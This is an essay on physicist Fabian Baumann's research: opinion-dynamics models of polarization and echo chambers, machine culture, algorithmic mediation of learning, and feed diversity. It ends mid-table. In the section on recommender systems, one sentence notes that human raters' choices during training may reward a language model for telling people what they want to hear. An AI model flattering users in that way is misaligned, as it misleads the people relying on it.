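# Fabian Baumann: from the physics of opinion dynamics to research on machine culture and AI agents

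## Baumann's career and the ideas his work rests on

Fabian Baumann is a physicist by training who builds mathematical models of how opinions, culture and information spread through groups. He took his doctorate in theoretical physics at Humboldt University Berlin, moved to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also in Berlin, and now works at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia. His early papers deal with political polarization, later ones with the effect of algorithms on culture, and the newest, from November 2026, with networks of AI agents. He did nearly all of this work with co-authors, so its claims are theirs as well as his.

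### From Berlin to Philadelphia

The order of Baumann's career stages comes from *Fabian Baumann, PhD*, a short biography on the website of MindCORE, the Pennsylvania programme that gave him his fellowship. The biography has no dates, so the years have to come from papers and event programmes.

The earliest firm date in Baumann's career is 2019, when he, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues presented their first model of polarization in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*. Baumann gave Humboldt's Institute for Physics as his address. The German and São Paulo research foundations funded the work through an international research training group, a German scheme for educating doctoral students, so he was probably still writing his thesis. His institutional biographies don't give the thesis's title, year or supervisor. Igor Sokolov, a physicist at the same institute,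 co-wrote the paper, but that doesn't establish that he supervised the thesis.

By 2023 Baumann was a postdoc at Max Planck, according to the programme of an April 2023 symposium on how online platforms amplify content, held by the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists him in the Center for Humans and Machines, which the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan directs. His interests had widened by then. According to the Knight Institute's undated biography, *Fabian Baumann*, he was studying how social interaction and intelligent algorithms together shape how culture evolves, and he had added natural language processing to his mathematical tools.

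That biography is out of date, since it still lists him in Berlin. The May 2026 version of *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a long review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, lists him in the University of Pennsylvania's Department of Biology. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, by Baumann and Starnini (November 2026), also lists him at Penn, and in it Baumann thanks MindCORE for a fellowship. Although he is a physicist, a biology department fits his stated aim at Penn, which is to combine computational tools with ideas from evolutionary theory and cognitive science, and to test models with behavioural experiments.

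MindCORE is the University of Pennsylvania's interdisciplinary effort to understand human intelligence and behaviour. It awards about two of these postdoctoral fellowships a year, each with a research budget of $20,000, and expects fellows to work with faculty from several disciplines while setting up their own research programme. The fellowships are temporary, early-career posts with one-year terms, renewable for up to three years.

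The entry for *Fabian Baumann* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, appears to mix his papers with those of a namesake in business informatics. These include a 2021 paper on scheduling train staff and a 2023 paper on reusing business process models. The entry also lists a 2017 neuroscience paper with Moritz Augustin, Josef Ladenbauer and Klaus Obermayer on simplified models of networks of neurons, which could be his. The 2019 polarization model uses a kind of mathematical function that also appears in models of neural systems, as noted in the paper, but this is weak evidence. His biographies don't mention any such work, and the attribution remains unconfirmed.

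### Collaborators

Michele Starnini has worked with Baumann the longest. He was at the ISI Foundation in Turin when they published the 2019 model and is now an engineering researcher at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. The two also wrote the review, the paper on AI agents, and a 2020 follow-up to the model on opinions about several topics at once.

Sokolov and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen were the other two co-authors on both Berlin papers. Sokolov worked in theoretical physics at Baumann's own institute. Lorenz-Spreen is also a physicist, with a 2018 doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin, but he had moved into studying online behaviour. His publications listed by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development include work on the speed of collective attention, on digital media and democracy, and on helping people spot personally targeted advertising. He was already at Max Planck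 in 2019, and he and Baumann co-wrote the contribution to the 2023 symposium.

The second group came from Rahwan's centre. According to metaLAB's *Levin Brinkmann*, Brinkmann led the effort to introduce the concept of "machine culture", meaning culture that machines generate or mediate. He had earlier built an AI assistant for professional stylists at a fashion startup. According to Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Levin Brinkmann*, he studied physics at Göttingen and combines machine learning with social experiments. The article "Machine culture" appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 with fifteen authors. Brinkmann is listed first, Baumann second and Rahwan last. The list also includes Agnieszka Czaplicka, another of Baumann's collaborators from this period. Rahwan brought in the wider research programme on AI and culture. He and Baumann also wrote a 2024 paper with computer scientists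 on the trade-off between engagement and diversity in social media feeds.

The public knows Baumann's views on AI through joint papers like these. Rahwan, rather than Baumann, was the guest on DISI's podcast episode on the subject, *The rise of machine culture*. The closest thing to a personal statement is in Baumann's MindCORE biography, which lists among his research questions whether the spread of AI will lead to "qualitative changes in the way humans produce and transmit cultural artifacts". It doesn't say what he expects the answer to be.

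### Why physicists model opinions

Physicists explain properties that a gas has only as a whole, such as temperature, by ignoring most details of individual molecules and working out statistically what very many of them do together. Starnini and colleagues argue for treating societies in a similar way. Common languages emerge without anyone decreeing them, public opinion drifts into consensus or splits into camps, and votes in different elections follow similar distributions. Researchers hope to trace such regularities back to large numbers of simple interactions. Opinion dynamics is the branch of this work that studies how people's opinions change as they influence one another, and its first models date from the 1970s and early 1980s.

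The first step in building such a model is to turn opinions into numbers. The crudest choice is +1 for yes and −1 for no, which makes a population look like the Ising model, a classic description of a magnet in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. Starnini and colleagues concede that this may look like a physicist's oversimplification, but point out that psychologists also use binary opinions. Other models use a continuous scale. In the 2019 model, an opinion can be any real number, whose sign gives the side a person is on and whose size gives the strength of their conviction.

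Surveys also use scales, and respondents can misread them. A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle option, but many respondents seem to treat 5 as the middle, which it is only on a scale from 0 to 10. This matters for studying polarization, which in Baumann's papers means a distribution of opinions with two well-separated peaks on either side of neutral. If respondents and researchers disagree about where neutral is, some respondents will be counted on the wrong side of it.

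The modeller then needs a rule for how opinions change. The oldest and simplest is assimilation, in which people move towards the opinions of those they talk to. Suppose one person stands at −1 and another at +1, and at each meeting both move a quarter of the way towards the other. After one meeting they stand at −0.5 and +0.5, after two at −0.25 and +0.25, and so on until they agree. A large population also comes to agree, as long as some chain of contacts links every pair of people.

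Baumann and colleagues start from a mismatch between the traditional models and survey results. The models predict that easy, unrestricted contact on social media should produce consensus, but researchers have found distributions of opinion with two peaks on issues such as abortion and global warming. The averaging rule therefore needs an addition, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

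Most modellers would agree that people are not molecules, but would judge a simple rule by whether it reproduces the pattern in the data. I think that test is a more serious problem than the simplification. Starnini and colleagues describe several mechanisms that can each polarize a model population: people may push away from those they disagree with, reinforce one another in a shared direction, or give more weight to views close to their own, or an algorithm may choose what they see. If all of these produce two peaks of opinion, finding two peaks in the data does not show which mechanism was at work. The data are also often indirect, because researchers rarely observe an opinion itself and have to infer it from a survey answer, a vote or a shared link.

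### Mean-field theory and homophily

The effects of even a simple rule are hard to work out in a large population. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who each say yes or no to a question, and every week each of them asks three others and adopts the majority view among the three. An exact account would have to cover all 2<sup>1000</sup> possible arrangements of yeses and noes.

Physicists get around this with mean-field theory, which replaces the many individual influences on a person with their average. For the town, this means assuming that everyone picks their three people at random from the whole population, so the only number that matters is *p*, the share of people who say yes. The chance that at least two out of three say yes is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and this is next week's share. If *p* starts at 40 per cent, it falls to 35, then 28, then 20, and eventually nobody says yes. If it starts at 60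 per cent, it rises to 65 and keeps rising until everyone does. At exactly 50 per cent it stays the same. The formula therefore gives the tipping point for the whole town without tracking individual residents.

Using the town's average relies on an assumption about whom people ask. Suppose the 40 per cent who say yes mostly live in one neighbourhood, where they make up nine in ten residents, and ask only their neighbours. The town's average is then the wrong one to use for them. In a week, the share of yeses in their neighbourhood rises from 90 to 97 per cent, and the town's minority view survives.

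Clusters of this kind are common, partly because of homophily, the tendency to interact with similar people. Homophily is easy to confuse with influence in data, because a group of friends may agree either because they persuaded one another or because they became friends after finding that they agreed. In the 2019 model, the chance that one person contacts another falls as a power of the distance between their opinions. With an exponent of 2, somebody half as far away in opinion is four times as likely to be the contact. Baumann and colleagues note that this exponent can represent both people's own preferences and a platform's algorithm that shows them like-minded users. Using one exponent for both keeps the model simple, but it can't then be used to divide responsibility between the users and the platform.

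Baumann's work uses both ideas, though they are hard to combine. In 2019 he and his co-authors had to leave out homophily to derive a mean-field formula for the point at which consensus breaks down, but simulations showed that the formula still worked when homophily was moderate. In the 2026 paper Baumann and Starnini use a finer version of mean-field theory, which tracks how many contacts each agent has and averages over the rest. It assumes that an agent's contacts are mostly not in contact with one another. This assumption holds well for the artificial networks they tested, but the theory is less accurate on networks with tight clusters, and real social networks tend to have many of them.

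### Cultural evolution

Starnini and colleagues' review leaves out the neighbouring subjects of cultural dynamics and social contagion, which is the spread of behaviours and information from person to person. Baumann took up cultural dynamics at Max Planck and social contagion in the paper on AI agents.

The theory of cultural evolution applies Darwin's scheme of variation, transmission and selection to things people learn from each other, such as a recipe for bread. Variation arises when one baker lets the dough rise overnight and another misremembers the amount of salt. Transmission is the copying of these versions by apprentices who watch or readers who follow a book. Selection means that people copy some versions more than others, perhaps because the bread is better, perhaps only because a famous baker makes it that way. If this continues for long enough, the bread changes, though nobody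 planned the result. Recipes differ from genes in that a baker can change one on purpose and a learner can take one from anyone, not just from two parents. When improvements build up over generations beyond what one person could have invented, researchers call it cumulative culture.

*Machine Culture*, the web page of Rahwan's research project on the subject, describes cultural evolution more briefly as "the innovation and transmission of new ideas and behaviors". That phrase omits selection, the part of the process where an algorithm's involvement is easiest to see. A feed that ranks posts helps determine which versions people see, and so which ones they can copy.

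That effect is harder to measure, as Baumann and Lorenz-Spreen explain in their symposium contribution, *Field Experiments on the Impact of Algorithmic Curation on Content Consumption Behavior*. On a real platform, the user and the feed influence each other, and observation alone can't separate the two influences. In a laboratory, the posts are often artificial. They proposed to pay Twitter users to switch between the personalized and chronological feeds, and to record what appeared on their screens.

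### LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to make its decisions. In a simulation, the researcher can describe a situation in words, send the description to the model and treat the reply as the agent's decision. Baumann and Starnini's agents receive a social media post, the number of accounts they follow and the number of those accounts that have shared the post. They then answer yes or no to sharing it.

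LLM agents appeal to researchers who model opinions, who no longer have to invent the rule for how each agent responds to others. In the town above, "ask three people and go with the majority" was an assumption, and most models of human groups contain one like it. Researchers can rarely measure how a person responds to the people around them outside small experiments, and people may behave differently in a laboratory. With an LLM agent, a researcher can ask the same question 200 times, count the yeses, change one detail and repeat the test.

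Baumann and Starnini kept their agents simple to make this work, giving them a one-line persona, no memory, and no information about who had shared the post. Agents that companies deploy usually have more than this. Memory alone makes each decision depend on earlier ones, so the share of yeses in 200 separate trials no longer fully describes the agent.

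## The Berlin models of echo chambers and polarization

The 2019 model appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2020, and Baumann's later work on polarization builds on it. Baumann and colleagues wanted to explain how people who start with moderate opinions can end up in two extreme camps, even if nobody responds to opponents by moving further from their views. Their explanation is that people who agree make one another more extreme, and that people mostly talk to those they agree with.

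### How the 2019 model works

The model follows 1,000 simulated people, or agents. The opinion of agent *i* is a number *x*<sub>i</sub>, which changes over time according to the equation

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>i</sub> + *K* Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub>(*t*) tanh(α*x*<sub>j</sub>).

The term −*x*<sub>i</sub> makes opinions fade. An agent that hears from nobody drifts back towards neutral, losing half the strength of its opinion every 0.7 units of time. The sum is the combined influence of everyone the agent hears from. *A*<sub>ij</sub>(*t*) is 1 if agent *i* hears from agent *j* at time *t* and 0 if not. *K* sets the overall strength of social influence.

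The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Each agent therefore pushes its contacts in the positive or negative direction, depending on the sign of its own opinion. Agents with stronger opinions push harder, but only up to a limit. The parameter α, the controversialness of the topic, sets how strong an opinion must be for an agent's influence to come close to that limit. An agent with a mild opinion of 0.2 exerts 1 per cent of the maximum influence at α = 0.05 and 54 per cent at α = 3.

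Unlike averaging, this rule can make agents who agree more extreme. Two agents at +0.5 would stay there if they averaged their opinions, but in this model each pushes the other upwards, and with enough contacts both can pass +1. The idea comes from psychological research on group polarization, which found that people with moderate views can become more extreme by discussing them in a group. Agents on opposite sides still pull each other towards the middle.

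The contacts change at every step of the simulation. Each agent has a fixed activity, its chance of being active in any one step. Activities run from 0.01 to 1 and follow a power law with an exponent of 2.1, a pattern that researchers have measured in real communication. Half the agents are therefore active in fewer than 2 per cent of steps, while a few are active almost all the time. An active agent contacts and influences ten others, each of which influences it in return with probability *r*, usually 0.5. The program then adjusts all opinions slightly, deletes the contacts and starts again. Contacts change about 100 times faster than opinions, because people rarely change their minds after one conversation.

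Homophily affects which ten agents an active agent contacts. Its strength depends on β, the exponent that links the chance of contact to distance in opinion. At β = 0, distance makes no difference.

### Three outcomes and a threshold

The simulations start with opinions spread evenly between −1 and +1. With *K* = 3, α = 0.05 and β = 2, all opinions shrink to zero, a neutral consensus. With α = 3 and no homophily, opinions grow stronger and all agents end up on one side, determined by chance. Baumann and colleagues call this one-sided radicalization. With α = 3 and β = 3, the population polarizes, splitting into two camps that move away from neutral in opposite directions.

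Whether opinions fade or grow depends on whether social influence makes up for the fading. Suppose everyone has the same small opinion *x*. Each agent loses *x* per unit of time. It gains about *K*α*x* from each agent it hears from, because tanh(α*x*) is almost equal to α*x* when *x* is small. If active agents make *m* contacts each and the mean activity is ⟨*a*⟩, an agent receives on average *m*⟨*a*⟩ contacts from others and *rm*⟨*a*⟩ replies to its own. Gain and loss balance when α has the critical value

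α<sub>c</sub> ≈ 1 / ((1 + *r*)*Km*⟨*a*⟩).

The activities in the simulations have a mean of about 0.041. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, an agent hears from 0.61 others per step on average, and with *K* = 3 the critical value of α is about 0.54. Agents regain only 9 per cent of what they lose at α = 0.05, so their opinions fade, but at α = 3 they gain five and a half times as much as they lose, and even tiny opinions grow until tanh nears its limit.

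More contact lowers the threshold because *m* and ⟨*a*⟩ are both in the denominator. In averaging models, by contrast, more contact favours agreement. Homophily is not in the formula and mainly affects what replaces the consensus once it breaks down.

Polarization in this model is metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but not forever. Chance fluctuations in who talks to whom eventually tip everyone onto one side. The expected lifetime of the split grows at least exponentially with β, because the camps almost stop communicating. At high β, the researchers could not run simulations long enough to see it end. This feature is hard to test, because a survey covering a few decades couldn't distinguish such a split from a permanent one. The initial opinions matter less, since two camps formed even when those opinions ran from −0.1 to +1.9, with nearly everyone on the positive side.

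Agents in a polarized population mostly hear from their own camp, so they are in echo chambers. Starnini and colleagues conclude from models of this type that reinforcement and homophily together produce both the camps and the echo chambers, which therefore appear together without one causing the other. This differs from the common view that echo chambers cause polarization.

### The comparison with Twitter

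Baumann and colleagues compared the model with tweets that other researchers had collected about gun control (1,838 users), Obamacare (4,828) and abortion (4,130). Each set covers a week around an event that drew attention to the topic. A user's opinion is the average political leaning of the news sites they linked to, on a scale from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative.

On all three topics, the distribution of opinions had two peaks, as in the model's polarized state. More active users held more extreme opinions, so a graph of activity against opinion was U-shaped, and the model produced a similar curve. Users also tended to follow accounts with opinions like their own. When the researchers plotted each user's opinion against the average opinion of the accounts they followed, most users fell into two clusters, one on each side of the issue. The simulated agents formed the same two clusters.

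These matches are qualitative. Twitter scores stop at −1 and +1 while the model's opinions have no limit, so only the shapes of the curves could match. The researchers set *r* at 0.65, close to the values they measured on Twitter, but they did not estimate *K*, α or β from the data. They also used different values for each comparison. For example, α was 3 for the activity curve and 4.5 for the echo chambers. All three topics were controversial. A comparison with a calm topic would have tested the model's central claim that low controversialness leads to consensus.

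The match on activity is also less impressive than it looks, because it follows almost directly from the equation. Active agents get more replies, so the sum in the equation has more terms for them. Without homophily, and with *K* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, the strongest opinion an agent can sustain on average is about 1.4 for the least active agents and 16 for the most active. On Twitter, people could instead post more because they already have strong opinions, and a single week of tweets isn't enough to tell which causes which.

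### Several topics at once

Opinions on different topics are often correlated, even when the topics seem largely unrelated. *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation of this issue alignment, using a model in which each agent has an opinion on every topic and topics can overlap.

They treat topics as axes in space. Two topics with nothing in common are at right angles. Topics that share arguments, such as the rights of same-sex couples and of transgender people, are at a smaller angle δ. Their overlap is cos δ, which is 0 at right angles and approaches 1 as the axes come together. When agent *j* influences somebody on topic *u*, its opinion on topic *v* now counts too, so the influence becomes

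tanh(α[*x*<sub>j</sub><sup>(u)</sup> + cos δ · *x*<sub>j</sub><sup>(v)</sup>]),

and the same holds with *u* and *v* exchanged.

At an angle of 45 degrees, the overlap is 0.71. For an agent at +1 on both topics, the square brackets contain 1.71. For an agent at +1 on *u* and −1 on *v*, they contain only 0.29 for topic *u*, because the two opinions partly cancel out. An agent at +1 on *u* and −0.5 on *v* pushes its contacts in favour of *v*, which it mildly opposes, because −0.5 + 0.71 is positive. Mixed combinations therefore tend not to last. In the simulations with this overlap, they died out, leaving two camps that each took the same side on both topics, with a correlation close to 1. Without overlap, all four combinations survived and the correlation was 0.02.

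Overlap also makes consensus more fragile. Contacts are always mutual in this version, so *r* is 1, and the threshold for two topics is

α<sub>c</sub> = 1 / (2*Km*⟨*a*⟩(1 + cos δ)).

With *K*, *m* and ⟨*a*⟩ as before, the threshold is 0.41 for unrelated topics and 0.24 for topics at 45 degrees.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that opinions on more controversial topics are more likely to be correlated. Their mean-field equations support this only up to a certain level of controversialness, α. With an overlap of 0.2 and units where 2*Km*⟨*a*⟩ equals 1, the equations give consensus below α ≈ 0.83 and two aligned camps above it. From about α = 1.5, however, the mixed camps are also stable, because tanh is then close to its limit even for agents whose opinions partly cancel out. In this approximation, where agents hear only from like-minded agents, very high controversialness therefore allows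 unusual combinations of opinions to persist.

Opinions on two unrelated topics can become correlated when a third topic overlaps with both. In a simulation with three unrelated topics, the correlations between opinions stayed between 0.11 and 0.17. When the third topic overlapped with both of the others, all the correlations rose to nearly 1, although the first two topics were still at right angles. So if opinions on two unrelated questions are correlated in a survey, the reason may be a topic the survey didn't cover. The overlap in this example was very large, though, because the third axis was apparently at 45 degrees to each of the others, which is as close to both as it can get.

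The researchers looked for the same patterns in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. They chose 67 questions whose answers showed both which side a respondent took and how strongly, and left out questions about parties and candidates. They measured polarization by the variance of the answers to a question and alignment by the correlation between the answers to pairs of questions.

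| Pair of questions | Variances | Correlation | State in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade agreements; use of military force | 0.08 and 0.25 | 0.02 | Consensus |
| Voting as a duty or a choice; Obamacare | 0.58 and 0.64 | 0.03 | Polarization without alignment |
| Bathrooms for transgender people; wall on the Mexican border | 0.62 and 0.49 | 0.44 | Polarization with alignment |

The last pair is the most interesting because the two questions have no obvious arguments in common. But a correlation of 0.44 is well below the near-perfect correlation in the simulations, and the average over all pairs was 0.2. Party loyalty is an obvious alternative explanation, since voters may take their opinions on both bathrooms and the wall from the party they support, and the model doesn't include parties.

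The model is also hard to refute with these data, because nobody measured the overlap between topics independently. If two unrelated questions are correlated, a small overlap or a hidden third topic can always account for it. Baumann and colleagues suggest estimating overlap from news articles, which would solve this problem. They also acknowledge that the survey does not record who talks to whom or how opinions change, and that they know of no data set with all of this for a large range of topics.

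### Stubborn agents and fading opinions

Both models assume that people have no preferences of their own. In them, somebody who stops talking about abortion gradually stops having an opinion on it, which is implausible for anyone whose view rests on religion or personal experience. Because of this assumption, the models can show that polarization can arise from social influence alone, but not how much of real polarization arises that way.

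Baumann had studied the opposite case with Sokolov and Tyloo in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation* (2019), which used an averaging model where a few stubborn agents are also constantly pulled towards a fixed opinion of their own. A single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to that opinion. Two with opposite views keep the population divided permanently, and other agents side with whichever of the two is closer to them in the network. Closeness depends on all the paths between two agents, much as electrical resistance does in a circuit. Disagreement was greater in networks with separate communities and smaller in those with many shortcuts. The model is simple, but experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported a closely related one by Friedkin and Johnsen.

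### Later tests and extensions

The reinforcement rule has some experimental support. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hobolt and colleagues in which people in Britain discussed immigration policy over Zoom. Opinions became more extreme after discussions among like-minded people. In experiments by Takács and colleagues, people who saw opinions far from their own were more likely to move towards them than away, which fits the assumption that opponents pull each other's opinions closer. However, when Bail and colleagues used a bot to show conservatives on Twitter posts expressing opposing views, their opinions became more extreme.

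Since β combines the effects of users' preferences and platforms' algorithms, some later models include a separate rule for the algorithm. In one by Santos and colleagues, the algorithm connects users who have contacts in common, and polarization can arise even though nobody avoids opposing views. Starnini and colleagues include this model among the extensions of the 2019 model.

Other researchers have used the 2019 model to look for ways to reduce polarization. Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2021), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, first made agents contact opponents more often. This did not help, and many populations ended up on one side of the issue or became even more polarized. That result follows from the original model, in which removing homophily leads to one-sided radicalization rather than moderation.

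Currin and colleagues then added a "random dynamical nudge" to the equation. At each step, every agent gets its own random sample of 30 opinions, and its opinion shifts by an amount that depends on the difference between the sample's average and the whole population's. A moderate nudge merged the two camps into one group centred on neutral, but a stronger one made opinions more extreme again. They suggest that social media companies could use a version of the nudge. But the difference between the two averages averages out to zero over time, so the nudge amounts to random noise, and pure noise also worked in their simulations. Although a platform can show people a random selection of posts, it can't add noise directly to their opinions.

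In *Ideological polarization in static networks*, Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison with survey data. They put the two-topic model on a fixed network, where agents can't choose their contacts but give more weight to those with similar opinions. When social influence is strong, two aligned camps are stable if β is above 1, while four camps need a β of at least 1.145. Polarization is therefore harder to sustain when there are more combinations of opinions, because people who disagree on one topic may still agree on the other.

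Di Ciocco and colleagues then took 11 questions from the 2020 ANES, which gave 55 pairs, and searched for the values of β and cos δ whose simulations most resembled the answers to each pair. Pairs with little polarization matched simulations with low homophily and no overlap. The more polarized pairs matched either high homophily with low overlap or low homophily with high overlap. This improves on choosing three examples because it places every pair by the same numerical measure. But the search returns a closest match for any data, even data the model describes badly. They also had to leave out the many respondents who took no position, because the model has no such agents.

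### What it would take to validate the models

Starnini and colleagues distinguish between calibrating a model by estimating plausible values for its parameters, often from observations of individual behaviour, and validating it by testing its predictions against data. They note that many models aim only to show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern such as polarization. The Berlin models do show this. They are also partly calibrated, since the distribution of activities and the value of *r* on Twitter come from data, but *K*, α and β do not.

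Starnini and colleagues write in their review that data on opinions are "sparse compared to the abundance of opinion dynamics models", a complaint reviewers have made for more than a decade. They defend simple models as a way to explore possible mechanisms and ask what-if questions. They also describe newer statistical methods that estimate a model's parameters directly from records of people's behaviour. Researchers have applied these methods mostly to other models, such as those in which people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own.

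In 2023, Liu and colleagues published a rival model, partly inspired by the Berlin models. Its agents average their opinions with those of their contacts, and links between them form and break through homophily. If the averaging is slow enough, the population still splits into two nearly separate camps, and the model reproduces some statistics of Facebook and blog data. But averaging can't make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person at the start, whereas the reinforcement in the Berlin models can. Researchers need better data to look for this difference, which they could get by following the same people and their contacts over time. Starnini and colleagues hope to see more laboratory experiments and more projects in which members of the public donate data on their opinions and interactions.

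## Machine culture and the Max Planck studies of algorithms

The Berlin models don't separate the effect of algorithms from that of users' own preferences, but at Max Planck, Baumann and his co-authors studied the algorithms themselves. Their framework comes from *Machine Culture*, a 2023 article by Brinkmann, Baumann and others. They argue that intelligent machines are changing cultural variation, transmission and selection, and that culture changes rapidly when all three change together. Their historical example is Europe between 1300 and 1600, which acquired gunpowder from China (variation), the printing press (transmission) and a renewed interest in Classical ideals (selection).

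Brinkmann and Rahwan conceived the article, according to its statement of contributions. Baumann was one of seven equal contributors who prepared the manuscript, but the statement doesn't identify which ideas or passages are his.

### How machines change culture

The best-documented example of new variation is the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone further from the edge than tradition recommends so early on. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play this move at 1 in 10,000. The program had first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people already used, and found better ones.

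The quality of professional Go players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but it rose abruptly after the match. The players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also developed new ones that neither they nor AlphaGo had played before. A program similar to AlphaGo Zero rated the decisions, so machine-like moves were bound to score well. But such a program plays better than any human, so its ratings are still a reasonable measure of skill.

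Chatbots change cultural transmission because they can both store knowledge, like a book, and answer questions about it, like a teacher. People have used language models to help revive languages that are close to extinction. But the models are weakest in languages with little training text, so using one to polish writing in a small language may remove some of what makes that language distinctive. Models also pick up biases from their training text, such as assumptions about the gender of nurses and doctors, and can add these to the texts they edit.

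Recommender systems change selection. If two users like the same films and music, the system may recommend to one of them a book that the other enjoyed. This affects which books people read and talk about, without adding new ones. On X, formerly Twitter, the "who to follow" feature disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular. People also select among machines. They choose which chatbot to use, and human raters pick the best of several answers during training, which may reward a model for telling people what they want to hear.

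Brinkmann, Baumann and their co-authors describe two opposite dangers. A few dominant models could make culture more uniform, especially if they train on text generated by earlier models. Repeated training of this kind can cause "model collapse", in which a model's output narrows to a few common patterns. Personalized models could instead confirm each person's existing views until people no longer share an understanding of the world, which the article compares to the Tower of Babel. Possible benefits include new combinations of ideas from fields or communities that have little contact, better preservation of knowledge, and feeds that promote posts likely to increase trust between opposing groups.

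The article leaves several questions open. Nobody knows how much of cultural change is due to algorithms, since there is no culture without tools to compare with. It is also unclear how much diversity is healthy, how a community should decide which values go into a model, or how anyone could check that the model contains them.

The framework is hard to test because its table of "tentative conjectures" often allows for opposite outcomes, so almost any finding would fit. Image generators may help people take part in creative work or crowd them out, machines may amplify biases or reduce them, and recommended contacts may lead to more chance encounters or fewer. Testable predictions have to come from more specific studies, several of which Baumann co-wrote.

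### Learning from neighbours and from an algorithm

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) models what happens when people learn partly from each other and partly from an algorithm. "Algorithmic mediation" here means that a system such as a search engine or chatbot gathers what people know and passes it on. Czaplicka wrote the software, and all three worked on the concept and the text.

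The model has 100 agents in a random network, each with *k* neighbours on average. Agents collect cultural traits, which could be skills or inventions. The traits come in levels, and an agent must have a trait on one level before it can acquire one on the next. Each trait has a payoff that measures how useful it is. About half of all possible traits are worthless, and a few have a payoff of around 50.

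At each step, an agent tries to learn a trait on its next level:

- With probability *r*, it asks the algorithm, which knows every trait that anyone has invented and recommends the one with the highest payoff on that level. This costs 1 unit of effort.
- Otherwise, it looks to the neighbour with the highest total payoff and copies a trait if that neighbour is on a higher level. This costs 5 units.
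- If it can't learn anything, it tries to invent a trait, which costs 10 units and fails if the trait is worthless.

Agents start with 1,000 units of effort. On average, one agent dies per step and a newcomer without traits takes its place. The researchers varied *r* from 0 to 1 and *k* from about one neighbour to a network in which every agent is connected to every other. They ran each combination 200 times and recorded the average level, the number of different traits and the average payoff.

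Without the algorithm, agents with more neighbours reached higher levels but invented fewer traits, and the average payoff was highest at a moderate number of neighbours. More use of the algorithm also raised the average level. But the payoff peaked when agents had about one neighbour each and used the algorithm around 70 per cent of the time. It was never highest when they relied only on the algorithm or only on their neighbours. The best value of *r* was lower in denser networks.

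In the model, relying entirely on the algorithm works badly because agents invent only when they have nothing to copy. If they always ask the algorithm, then once someone finds a useful trait on a level, everyone who arrives later usually copies it instead of looking for another. That trait is probably mediocre, since good ones are rare. If agents sometimes turn to their neighbours instead, they often find that none are ahead of them and have to invent something. The algorithm can then pass the best of these inventions on to newcomers.

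Without the algorithm, agents that picked a neighbour at random did much worse than those that picked the most successful one, but with heavy use of the algorithm they did better. The same mechanism explains this reversal. A random neighbour is rarely far enough ahead to copy, so these agents invented more, and the whole population benefited.

This result depends on the assumption that people stop exploring when they can copy. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot may instead use the time saved to try something new. The algorithm in the model is also unrealistically good, because it has access to the true value of every trait and recommends the best. Czaplicka and colleagues acknowledge that it has no biases, never changes in response to users and can't invent anything. They have not tested the model's predictions on people.

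### The price of a diverse feed

Social media feeds usually rank posts by how likely users are to respond to them, rather than by how useful they are. Many people assume this means a platform must choose between engagement and diversity. In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (2024), Baumann, Halpern and colleagues calculated how much engagement a platform would lose by guaranteeing every user some diversity.

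Their model divides tweets into *T* types. Users see tweets in two ways: accounts they follow retweet them, or the platform inserts them into the feed. For each type *t*, the number of tweets that each user sees changes from one step to the next according to

*x*<sub>t</sub>(*s* + 1) = *A*<sub>t</sub>*x*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) + *b*<sub>t</sub>.

Here *x*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) lists how many tweets of type *t* each user sees at step *s*. The matrix *A*<sub>t</sub> describes how retweets spread these tweets through the network, and *b*<sub>t</sub> lists how many the platform inserts for each user. The platform can insert a total of one tweet per user per step, which it can divide between types. The numbers eventually reach a steady state, because no user retweets everything.

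The problem is to choose the inserted tweets so that users retweet as much as possible while everyone sees at least δ tweets of every type per step. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly even when it is very large. The cost of diversity is the share of retweets the platform loses compared with the best it could do without this guarantee.

The main theorem limits this cost for any network. If each user retweets at least a share α of tweets, averaged over the types, and nobody retweets any type with a probability above β (not the homophily parameter of the Berlin models), then the cost is at most

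*T*δ(1 − α/β).

With four types, a δ of 0.05, an α of 0.02 and a β of 0.04, the platform loses at most 10 per cent of its retweets. If everyone retweeted all types equally often, α would equal β and diversity would not reduce retweets at all. The loss also never exceeds (*T* − 1)δ, which is 15 per cent here. This simpler limit matters more in practice, because some real users hardly retweet anything, which makes α close to zero.

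The researchers applied the model to 2016 tweets by 7,284 users who discussed abortion and 3,975 who discussed gun control. They grouped the 2,000 most common hashtags into types by which ones appeared together, and estimated how often each user retweeted each type. The table shows how much diversity a platform could guarantee for a given loss of engagement. In an even mix, the platform inserts equal amounts of every type.

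| Topic | Engagement lost | Guaranteed δ | δ as a share of an even mix | Theoretical maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
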